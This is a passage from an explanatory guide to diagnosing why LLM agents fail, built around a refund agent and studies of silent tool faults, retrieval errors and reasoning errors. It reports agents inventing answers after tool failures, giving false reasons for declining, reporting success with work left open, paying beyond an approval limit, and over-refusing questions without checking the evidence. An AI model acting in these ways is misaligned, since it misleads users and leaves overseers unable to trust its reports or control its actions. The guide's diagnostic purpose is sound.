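Suppose the seller has 400 orders. A database that ignores the lateness filter will return 400 for all three queries, so the two filtered counts will add up to 800 instead of 400. If a request has several conditions, the researchers repeat the test for each condition. The equation held in all 25 queries they tried on live services.

Checking that late and punctual orders add up to the total can fail for harmless reasons, such as orders with no recorded date or a total that changes between queries. It also misses errors that leave the counts consistent. If the carrier's feed records every delivery as five days earlier than it was, the late and punctual orders will still add up to the total. And if the fault has cleared since the incident, new queries won't show it.

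### Error messages can mislead

Explicit errors are easy to find in a log, but they don't necessarily indicate an upstream fault. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, studied agents that search the web for specific facts and agents that write long reports from many sources. They separate system-level errors, in which a tool call, search or page request goes wrong, from task-level errors, which agents make even when the tools work.

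Across four sets of search tasks, an agent built on the model MiroThinker-30B took 19,574 steps, and 7,242 of them contained a system-level error. By the study's count, only 1,256 of those errors (17%) involved a page that blocked the agent, no longer existed or had a format the agent couldn't read. In 4,627 cases (64%), the agent had picked the wrong tool, for example by typing a web address into a text search, so an investigator who treated every system-level error as an upstream fault would misdiagnose most of them.

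A log full of errors doesn't explain a failure either. On GAIA, a set of general research questions, 72% of the steps contained a system-level error, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, a harder test of web browsing, 25% of the steps contained such an error, and the agent answered 17% of the questions correctly. The tasks differ too much to compare the two rates fairly, but agents evidently recover from many visible errors.

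Task-level errors in search include stopping too early, writing poor queries and overlooking evidence already on the page. Yu and colleagues found that when writing reports, agents sometimes invented material to fill gaps in the evidence. This happened in 80 of 100 reports from a system using the model Step-3.5-Flash and in 25 of 100 from one using GPT-5. An agent that is blocked from a page can therefore log an error and still make a confident, unsupported claim in its report.

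### Could the agent have noticed?

An agent that acts on a false input may still be partly at fault. The investigator checks the context as it stood just before the decision for anything that could have exposed the false value. If the context contained a visible contradiction, the agent shares the fault; otherwise, the fault is wholly upstream.

Suppose the shop promised the parcel for 1 June and it arrived on 16 June, but the carrier's feed gave the delivery date as 11 June. If the customer wrote only "my parcel was late", the agent had no reason to doubt the feed. But if the customer wrote on 17 June that the parcel "came yesterday", the context contained two incompatible delivery dates, and the agent should have asked about them or passed the claim to a person. For the medical agents, the test is whether the response mentioned a total or a further page. It's best to have a colleague who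 doesn't know the answer check the context, because someone who does will see hints everywhere.

An experiment by Dip and colleagues shows how much such checks depend on the available evidence. Agents had to count matching records in a catalogue of 400, and the server silently returned wrong counts. A second AI model judged each response, and the harness blocked any it rejected. When the judge saw only the response, it had little evidence of an error, and 70.8% of the agents' answers were still wrong. When the same judge model also saw the results of the addition test described above, 6.1% were wrong.

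The agent could also have run extra queries, but whether it should have depends on its instructions. If the shop told it to compare every feed date with the proof of delivery and it skipped that step, it made a reasoning error. If the shop gave it neither that instruction nor access to the proof, blaming the agent will lead the shop to rewrite the agent's instructions while the feed keeps supplying wrong dates.

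The agent's share of the fault is much clearer when it has seen a warning. In the same experiments, an early version of the harness showed agents a warning that a count had failed a check, but they still reported that count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Their stated confidence fell, though, from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

### Experiments that corrupt tool responses

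In a fault-injection experiment, researchers corrupt a chosen response from a working tool and watch what the agent does. They know the right answer and when the fault entered, while an investigator of a real incident has to work out both. In an early example, *Tools Fail* (Sun and colleagues, 2024), models often accepted the results of a deliberately broken calculator. More recent experiments use agents that work through several steps.

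*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks involving things like files, share trading and travel bookings. Some runs contained a fault, which was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. An AI judge that didn't know whether a run contained a fault decided whether the agent had treated the tool's response as a problem.

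Kaynar and colleagues tested four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) with nine types of fault, using real files and databases and a local web server. They graded each of 2,100 faulted runs as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer given as fact) or an honest failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining.

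| Experiment | What it measured | Open errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treated the response as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent fabricated an answer | 15.3% (permission denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |
| Sethi and colleagues | Agent was dishonest | 0% (server error or timeout) | 3.5% (cut-off response) to 45.3% (redacted value) |

Other benchmarks show an effect in the same direction. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery fell by around 37% when faults were silent, and *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that performance dropped especially sharply when tool output was corrupted. Agents seem to react more to the error signal than to the content. Kraishan's figure of 58.8% is also less reassuring than it looks, because agents reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked correctly.

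Two of the results in the table appear to conflict. Incomplete data produced the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, while cut-off responses produced the least dishonesty in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because of how easily the agent could see that data was missing. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. Kaynar and colleagues returned some of the rows, so the agent could still compute a sum, and nothing in the result would show that it was incomplete.

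To test whether the content of a tool's response was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that content and kept the tool and the point of failure fixed. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. When data came back partial or garbled, they repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. An investigator may therefore find the bad value in the log only once, without comment, and shouldn't expect a long series of repeated calls.

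The evidence on whether more deliberation helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that models with an extended reasoning phase noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one. Kraishan counted only problems that the agent mentioned, so some of the gap could come from models that noticed problems but didn't mention them.

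Silent faults also cause errors in newer models. When Dip and colleagues put silent faults in every run and used no safeguard, three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs, compared with an average of 74.0% for seven open models. These rates apply only when a fault is present and do not measure how often faults occur.

### A missing input on the streets of San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, lights that Waymo's driverless taxis normally follow. The incident shows how a missing input can lead to harm even when the system handles it cautiously, although the software that drives the taxis isn't a language-model agent of the kind described here.

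Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. This went fairly smoothly at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but by evening the requests were overloading the staff. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. A representative later told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

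The three comparisons separate the causes. A whole district had lost power, but each car detected only a dark light and had no specific information about the wider outage. The cars followed their rules, which included requesting help. The failure was plainly visible, and the cars didn't mistake a dark light for a green one. But because they lacked information about the outage, they sent a person a separate request about each uncertain crossing, and Waymo had designed that procedure for a smaller fleet.

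Waymo's repair is consistent with this diagnosis. The company now sends its cars information about regional outages so that, at traffic lights that have lost power, they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its director of product management told a city hearing (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The diagnosis also came from Waymo, so the repair doesn't independently confirm it.

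### Repairs and their measured effects

The best repairs stop the fault before it reaches the model. When Li, Guo and colleagues put the accepted department names into the schema, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for each of nine real APIs, and 89.8% of answers were wrong. They then had the harness reject any request containing a parameter that the API's owner hadn't published, so the agent could see and fix an error that had previously been silent. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%.

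A tool that returns records one page at a time should also report the total number of records. Song and colleagues changed the medical tool to report how many records existed and how many the agent had already fetched. On the 30 tasks they had used to design the change, GPT-4.1's failures to find data fell from ten to zero. Its total failures fell only from 11 to five, because the agent had more records to read and four runs used up their text allowance. This kind of repair, combined with other tool changes such as pre-sorted results and built-in rule checks, raised average success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% across the five areas of work.

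To catch stale values, the other system can attach the time each value was last correct, and the harness can reject any that are too old. Stating each value's unit and plausible range would help catch errors such as a price in cents or a delivery dated before dispatch. These precautions are standard in software, but the experiments above didn't measure their effect on agents.

Agents also need an accepted way to report that they lack the information to answer. Sethi and colleagues found that none of nine widely used agent frameworks included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed. They added an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, and dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. But every tool response in that test was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would make an agent reject good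 data. The instruction also depends on the agent being able to detect that data is missing. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate, fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but it stayed at about 40% when agents received partial data.

Withholding a suspect value prevents more wrong answers than warning the agent about it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) attaches an advisory note to suspicious responses, but in tests by Dip and colleagues, 72.2% of answers were still wrong with this method. With a warning based on the addition test, 70.1% were wrong, or 18.2% when the agent was also allowed to answer "cannot be determined". When the harness withheld the count that failed the test, 1.7% were wrong.

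The drawback of the withholding harness is that the user often gets no answer. Under constant faults, agents with the harness gave a correct count in only 2.4% of runs, down from 16.4%, and mostly reported that they couldn't determine it. If one request in four were faulty, the researchers estimate, such an agent would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an agent without the harness would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. The harness's checks also miss some faults. On six new types of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

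Repeating every request is simpler, but it helps only if the fault clears by itself, and it's risky when the request changes something, such as by making a payment. In one set of tests, an agent whose harness sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. A refund agent should therefore retry the lookup but never the payment.

An agent handling refunds should usually stop when a date is missing, because a day's delay does little harm. But somebody has to deal with the claims it sets aside. If the carrier's feed fails for a whole afternoon, every claim will stop at once, and the shop will have the same problem Waymo had at the traffic lights.

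## Checking the retrieved documents and how the agent read them

Suppose the carrier's feed gave the right delivery date and the agent still paid €24, because it used the 5% rate for marketplace sellers instead of the shop's own 10%. The agent may have misread the policy, or it may never have received the line with the 10% rate, because a search component selects only a few passages from the policy page to give the model. An investigator needs to know what text reached the model before judging how the model read it.

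### How a document reaches the model

A RAG system prepares its collection in advance by splitting each document into short passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the agent sends a query, the system converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that compares each of these passages with the query more carefully and reorders them. The harness puts the top passages into the context, up to a length limit, and the agent's model writes an answer.

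The needed sentence can get lost at any of these points. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind and collected examples of its errors. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer, because that passage mentioned only "the country" and not its name. In another case, the search found the prison terms of two defendants, but the reranker put one of them, eight years, too low to reach the model. The model concluded that the other defendant, with four years, had the longer term.

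The refund policy could be split in the same way. If the heading "Marketplace sellers" ends up in one passage and "customers receive 5% for each full week" in the next, an agent that gets only the second passage can't tell that the rate doesn't apply. The agent will have read its text correctly, so the shop needs to change how it splits documents.

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured such losses on 500 questions. With passages of 80 tokens (words or parts of words), splitting the text and discarding very short fragments made 23 questions unanswerable before any search took place. With passages of 140 tokens, the number was three. Fetching more passages helped the search but eventually made the answers worse:

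| Passages fetched | Search found the right source | Answer text reached the model | Answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Muthyam used FLAN-T5-base, a small and old model, and truncated its input at 512 tokens, so some of the decline may come from text the model never received. Current models accept much longer inputs, and a fifth passage probably harms their performance much less.

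### Following the passage from the collection to the context

The investigator first identifies the text that would have answered the question. In this case, it is the sentence giving the 10% rate and the heading that limits that rate to the shop's own orders. The investigator then traces this text through the system.

| Check | Where to look | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the collection contain the answer? | The document store as it stood on the day | The shop never supplied the rule |
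| Did splitting keep the rule whole? | The stored passages | The rule lost its heading or its exceptions |
| Did the search find the passage? | The list of candidates | The query was poor, or the search failed on a good one |
| Did the passage reach the model? | The text in the context | The reranker put it too low, or the harness cut it for length |

If the retrieved documents don't contain the passage the agent needed, the fault is usually upstream, unless the agent wrote a bad query, such as "marketplace refund rate" for an order from the shop itself. The investigator can check by sending a plainer query to the same collection. If that query finds the passage, the agent's wording probably caused the failure.

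If the agent had all the evidence and its answer is still wrong, it misread the evidence or made a mistake in reasoning from it. Its written reasoning may help show which. If the policy pays 10%, then "the policy pays 5%" points to a misreading, while "the policy pays 10%, and 15 days is one full week" points to a reasoning error.

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, automated a sequence like this one to compare different RAG systems. They used a set of 2,556 questions about news articles that comes with a list of the exact sentences needed to answer each question. Their program gives every wrong answer the first label that fits:

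1. *Missing content*: the right response was "insufficient information", and the system gave a different answer.
2. *Wrong format*: the system ignored the required layout.
3. *Missed the top-ranked documents*: less than 70% of the evidence sentences were among the passages up for reranking.
4. *Not in context*: enough evidence was among those passages, but less than 70% of it reached the model.
5. *Not extracted*: 100% of the evidence reached the model, and the answer was still wrong.
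6. An AI judge sorts the remaining cases into answers at the wrong level of detail, incomplete answers and unknown causes.

Tian and colleagues chose 70% because systems often answered correctly with only part of the evidence. That threshold is reasonable for comparing systems across thousands of questions, but too lenient for investigating one refund. If the policy has four relevant sentences and the model received three, the case passes at 75%, even if the missing sentence was the one that limits the 5% rate to marketplace sellers. The investigator should instead check whether the model received every relevant sentence. The "missing content" label means that the system answered when it should have declined, not that somebody forgot to add a document.

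One of their case studies shows why all the checks are worth repeating after a repair. An expert compared passages that overlapped with their neighbours and passages that didn't, and found almost the same accuracy. Without the overlap, more evidence reached the reranking stage, but more of it then failed to reach the model. The expert then added a reranker, which that system had lacked. In another case study, large embedding and reranking models gave 55% accuracy and small ones 59%, because the large embedding model retrieved more passages that resembled the answer without containing it.

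### How often each stage is at fault

Leung and colleagues list 16 types of error across four stages and wrote a program to classify them. On English questions about finance, law and medicine, the program found 832 wrong answers. The researchers also classified 377 wrong answers by hand, looking for the earliest stage that went wrong.

| Stage | Program (832 errors) | People (377 errors) |
|---|---|---|
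| Splitting | 239 (28.7%) | 77 (20.4%) |
| Search | 262 (31.5%) | 161 (42.7%) |
| Reranking | 59 (7.1%) | 46 (12.2%) |
| Answering | 272 (32.7%) | 93 (24.7%) |

Both columns show most of the errors occurring before the model reads anything. For individual errors, though, the program chose the same stage as the annotators only 57.8% of the time, and it attributed too many errors to the model. Of the 122 hand-checked errors that it attributed to answering, the annotators traced 60 to an earlier stage.

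In the answering stage, the program labelled 178 errors as misinterpretation and only 34 as fabricated content, usually called hallucination. These proportions depend heavily on the collection. The program found no splitting errors in a second set of questions, for which people had already prepared self-contained Wikipedia passages.

### When the context isn't sufficient

A retrieved document can be relevant without containing enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali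 lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

In the refund case, a context that gives both rates but doesn't show who sold the item is insufficient. The definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so a policy page with the wrong rate can be sufficient. Checking sufficiency helps the investigator tell missing evidence from bad reading, but they still have to compare the page with the official policy.

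Joren and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether the context was sufficient to answer a question, and it was right on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. They then tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models made mistakes even when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by luck on questions with few possible answers. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that retrieval worked.

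The models also declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, whether or not the context contains the answer.

Later results show that how often a model makes unsupported claims depends heavily on its instructions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and point out any part it didn't cover reduced those rates to 0% and 6%. The test had only 30 cases, all written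 by one author, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the newest models have the opposite fault and decline to answer too often. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions about land change from satellite images, includes 12 questions that the evidence can't settle. Ten models each correctly declined these in at least 30 of 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. But GPT-6 Astra also declined 38.8% of the time on questions that called for recognising something in the images, usually without opening an image. It declined 25 of those questions on every attempt, though Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. When an agent reports that it couldn't find a rule, the investigator should therefore check whether it searched the documents.

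### Kinds of misreading

Some of the clearest published examples of misreading come from news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists checked the answers of four AI assistants against the facts and the sources the assistants cited. The table includes examples from this study, from Leung and colleagues, and from Mohammadi.

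| Kind | Correct information | What the system answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | A new law bans the sale and supply of disposable vapes | Buying them will be illegal | EBU |
| Superseded version | Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him | Francis is the current pope | EBU |
| Misstated number or date | A company changed its board in September 2021 | It did so in October 2021 | Leung and colleagues |
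| Satire taken as fact | A comedy segment on Radio France joked about Elon Musk's gesture | The joke, as evidence that he gave a Nazi salute | EBU |
| Overstatement | "Many job sites prohibit bots" | A flat "no" to whether they allow them | Mohammadi |
| Failure to abstain | The documents covered a company's 2018 but not its fundraising | The company raised no funds that December | Leung and colleagues |

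The error in the refund case is wrong scope. Overstatement is similar but easier to miss, because the answer stays close to the source's wording. In Mohammadi's test, overstatement was the main error left after the models were told to keep to the material. Even AI judges disagree about it. With those instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 2% of its own answers to covered parts contained unsupported additions, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged that 17% of the same answers did.

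The wrong date in the table was part of an answer that also contained a reasoning error. The question was which of two companies had changed its board earlier, and the other company did so in December. After giving October for the first company, the system concluded that December came earlier, so correcting the month alone would not have corrected the answer.

An agent can use a superseded document without misreading it. If the search returned only last year's policy, with no date on it, the agent couldn't have known it was out of date, and the fault is upstream. If the context contained both versions, or an expiry date, the fault is in the agent's reading. In the EBU study, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Satire raises the same problem, because splitting a document into chunks can separate a joke from the programme title that would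 identify it as comedy.

An agent can also fail to abstain for different reasons. If it assumes an event didn't happen because the document doesn't mention it, it has misread the document, whereas inventing a figure is a reasoning error. In both cases, the shop should also find out why the context lacked the answer.

### How often assistants misuse news sources

For the EBU study, one of the largest of its kind, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant problems with sources appeared in 31% of all answers, and with accuracy in 20%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, including some quotations that the assistants had apparently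 made up.

The 31% includes answers that cited no source, so it is not a rate of misreading. Gemini also raised the figure a lot, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. The journalists couldn't see which passages each model had received. Still, in some of their examples, the cited source clearly doesn't support the answer. Gemini, for instance, claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

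Those assistants are now out of date, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. But the same kinds of error still appear in newer tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six chatbots on emerging news differed substantially between regions and fell sharply when the prompt was imperfect.

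### Three tests for a suspected misreading

If the right passage was in the context, the investigator can change the context and ask the question again. They need to run each version several times, because the model's answers vary by chance.

The investigator reruns the agent with **only the verified passage**, which contains the answer, and the facts of the order. If the agent still applies 5%, it either can't interpret the passage or is reasoning badly from it. If it now applies 10%, something in the original context interfered. The test can't show what interfered, because it removes every other passage at once and also shortens the context. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent used the passage, since it may have known or guessed the answer.

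Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested models on judging political claims. Giving the models summaries of relevant articles by professional fact-checkers raised the best system's score from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such summaries can come close to stating the verdict, so the experiment shows the value of good evidence more than how well models read ordinary documents.

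**Remove one document at a time.** This test looks for the passage that pushed the agent towards its wrong answer. Let A be that answer, Q the question, C the full set of passages and dᵢ one of them. The influence of dᵢ is

Δᵢ = log p(A | Q, C) − log p(A | Q, C without dᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. For an answer of several tokens, p is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A positive Δᵢ means that the passage made the wrong answer more likely, and a negative one means that it worked against it.

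Suppose the model gives "5%" a probability of 0.80 with all the passages in place. Removing the passage on marketplace sellers lowers the probability to 0.08, while removing only a passage on gift cards lowers it to 0.78. With natural logarithms, the influence of the marketplace passage is log(0.80 / 0.08) ≈ 2.30 and that of the gift-card passage is log(0.80 / 0.78) ≈ 0.03, so the marketplace passage is the one to examine.

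The formula works best when the model answers directly. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, that text may already contain "5%", and the answer will stay probable whichever passage the investigator removes. The agent then has to redo its reasoning each time, and the investigator counts how often it arrives at 5%. Counting also works when a supplier doesn't disclose probabilities. Tian and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the user removes a passage, generates a new answer and checks whether it differs from the original.

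Removing a passage can fail to reveal its harm if another passage contains the same information. If two pages give the marketplace rate, removing either one alone may not change the answer, so the investigator should also remove similar passages together. Removal can also shift the position of the remaining text, which may itself affect the answer. Replacing the passage with an irrelevant one of the same length reduces that problem. A large Δᵢ shows that the passage had influence, but not whether it was false or had lost its heading, or whether the agent misread it.

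**Asking the question with no documents** can help show whether the agent answered from memory. A model may rely on information from its training, some of it out of date, instead of the text in front of it. If the agent gives the same wrong answer without documents, its memory is a likely source. In the EBU study, for example, Gemini wrote in May 2025 as if Donald Trump's re-election were only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Gemini may have answered from memory, or it may have used an older article among the retrieved passages. This test could help to tell the two apart.

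A match is still not proof, particularly on a yes-or-no question, where two unrelated mistakes will often agree. A refusal to answer without documents is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may still mix memory with what it reads once it has them. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question that Joren and colleagues asked it without documents but answered most of them once it had some, and part of what it then wrote may have come from memory.

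Memory is a smaller risk for facts that only the shop knows. Leung and colleagues' program attributed just four of the 832 errors to reliance on memory, probably because the questions concerned companies and court cases that the model couldn't have learned about in training. When documents and memory conflict, either can be wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Instructions to decline to answer worked well on small models when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading in this way. Some of Setiawan's methods ask the question again without documents and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the documents made a difference, but a person still has to find out which answer is correct.

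### What happens inside the model

These tests examine only what goes into the model and what comes out. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, as they answered questions that require facts from several passages. These models process text through a series of layers. The researchers traced how strongly each token influenced others from layer to layer and drew the result as a network. They then compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers for each of three sets of questions.

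Information passed through longer chains of steps in correct answers than in wrong ones, with more connections between tokens and less dependence on any single token. Influence in wrong answers was concentrated in a few places. A program trained on these patterns could recognise wrong answers better than the model could when asked to judge its own work, improving accuracy by about 11.5% on average.

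Guo and colleagues then used 667 questions with a mix of helpful and distracting passages. When the model answered wrongly, the words of the question had less influence on one another in the early layers, and they connected more strongly to parts of the answer that came from the retrieved text. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model relied on passages that resembled the question before it had worked out what the question meant. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it saw "late delivery" next to "5%" and looked no further.

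To test this, they strengthened the connections among the question's words in the early layers, weakened those words' connections to the retrieved text, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. That supports the interpretation, but they made all three changes together, so it isn't clear which one helped. Most of the wrong answers remained wrong. In the comparison of correct and wrong answers, the retrieved text may have lacked the necessary evidence in some of the failures, which could produce a different pattern for reasons unrelated to how the model read it. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model from a commercial developer can't use it.

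### Repairs

The right repair depends on where the passage got lost or misread. If splitting is at fault, the shop can divide documents at sentences or headings instead of after a fixed number of words. If the search misses good passages, the shop can rewrite the query, combine matching by meaning with matching by keyword, or fetch more candidates. A reranker that keeps ranking the right passage too low may need training on examples from the shop's own documents.

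Leung and colleagues tried two of these repairs. They split documents at sentences, and they fetched more passages and gave more of them to the model. Correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%, and errors fell from 832 to 534:

| Stage | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Answering | 272 | 288 |

Better retrieval did not reduce the total number of answering errors. On some questions, the model probably failed before because it lacked the evidence and fails now because it misuses the evidence.

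For those errors, the easiest repair is an instruction like Mohammadi's to answer only from the material and admit any gaps. It had a small drawback for Llama 3.1 8B, which then left out 7% of the parts that the material did cover. RAGAS, a common automated score for how closely an answer follows its sources, may be a poor measure of the instruction's effect, because Mohammadi found that it penalised even the statement "I don't have that information".

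A separate check can stop the agent from answering when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues combined such a check with the model's own confidence, and the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. They advise against blocking every answer with insufficient context, because many of those answers are correct. A shop paying refunds may still prefer to block them all, because a guessed amount is of little use to it even when correct.

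The harness can also require the agent to quote the sentence it relied on, as Tian and colleagues' system does, and can then confirm that those words appear in the context. This would catch invented quotations, but not cases where the agent quoted a genuine 5% rule and applied it to the wrong order.

To prevent that error, the shop can give every passage separate labels for seller type and validity dates, which stay with the text however the system splits it. The harness can then read the seller type from the order record and exclude rules for other sellers before the search, so the agent never has to choose between the two rates. This makes the choice of rule depend entirely on the order record. If the record lists the wrong seller type, the filter will remove the correct rule, and nothing in the agent's context will show that the rule existed.

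## Checking the agent's reasoning

The refund agent can have the right delivery date and the right rate and still pay €24, because it counts 15 days as one full week. Successful runs contain reasoning errors too, so finding an odd sentence in the agent's reasoning isn't enough to explain the payment.

### Ruling out the inputs

Comparisons with outside records and the policy page show whether the inputs were true and whether the agent read them correctly. Before blaming the reasoning, an investigator also has to establish that the inputs were enough to make the decision. One way is to ask a colleague to work out the refund using only the agent's context.

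If the policy offered "10% per week of delay" instead of 10% for each full week, one colleague might count two weeks and get €48, while another might include the third week, which had begun, and get €72. The shop couldn't fault an agent for choosing either amount and would need to rewrite the rule. €24 would still be an error, because neither reading gives one week.

The colleague's working also helps locate the error. If it runs "15 days, two full weeks, 20%, €48", the error is probably in the first line of the agent's reasoning that contradicts it. It would be fine for the agent to reach €48 by different steps.

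### Five common errors

| Error | Example | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | The agent counts 15 days as one full week | A line that doesn't follow from the one before |
| Dropped constraint | The agent notes that refunds above €40 need approval, then pays €48 without asking | A rule that later steps ignore |
| Wrong plan | The agent pays first and looks up the delivery date afterwards | Sensible steps in an order that can't work |
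| Stopping too early | The customer complained about two parcels, and the agent closes the case after one | A report of success with part of the request still open |
| Action that contradicts the reasoning | The agent writes "the customer is owed €48" and instructs the payment tool to send €24 | Two figures that should match and don't |

A dropped constraint is easy to confuse with a misreading. If the agent recorded the approval rule correctly in its notes but broke it in a later step, it read the rule correctly and failed to apply it. If it wrote that approval is optional, it misread the rule.

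Contradictory actions are the easiest of these errors to check. The software in *Diagnosing with Insights* gives a model the stated purpose of a step and the tool call that follows, then asks whether the type of action fits the purpose, whether the tool is suitable, and whether the call moves the task forward. For a payment, it is simpler and more reliable to compare the amount in the stated purpose with the amount in the call. The investigator should take both amounts from the model's raw output, because the harness could also have caused a mismatch by garbling the amount on its way to the payment tool.

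### How often planning goes wrong

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, gave agents the requirements for 50 real Python projects and had them write each program from scratch. The agents used Gemini 2.5 models, and the best setup met 53.5% of the requirements. The researchers then sampled 1,000 unmet requirements, had a model suggest a cause for each, and refined the suggestions by hand.

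| Stage | Share of issues | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 55.8% | Overlooked requirement (27.9%), misunderstood requirement (22.2%), unworkable design (5.6%) |
| Execution | 38.6% | Dependence on another feature that had failed (21.0%), handling only the simplest case (12.5%) |
| Verification | 5.7% | Tests too weak to expose the fault |

The 55.8% planning share includes cases where the agent misread a requirement it had been given, so it doesn't measure reasoning errors alone. Without those cases, the share falls to about a third. The labels also come from finished runs, so the causes are unconfirmed. Still, only 3.2% of the issues arose because a task was technically too hard for the model. Agents more often left out work they could probably have done.

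Planning can also do harm when a separate agent does it. In one team, a designer agent wrote a plan, a developer agent wrote the program, and a tester agent checked it. The team met 27.7% of the requirements on average, compared with 49.5% for a developer and tester without a designer. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer followed the plan even where the plan departed from the requirements, although the developer had both. When the plan is flawed, the designer has made the reasoning error, and the developer receives it as a bad upstream input.

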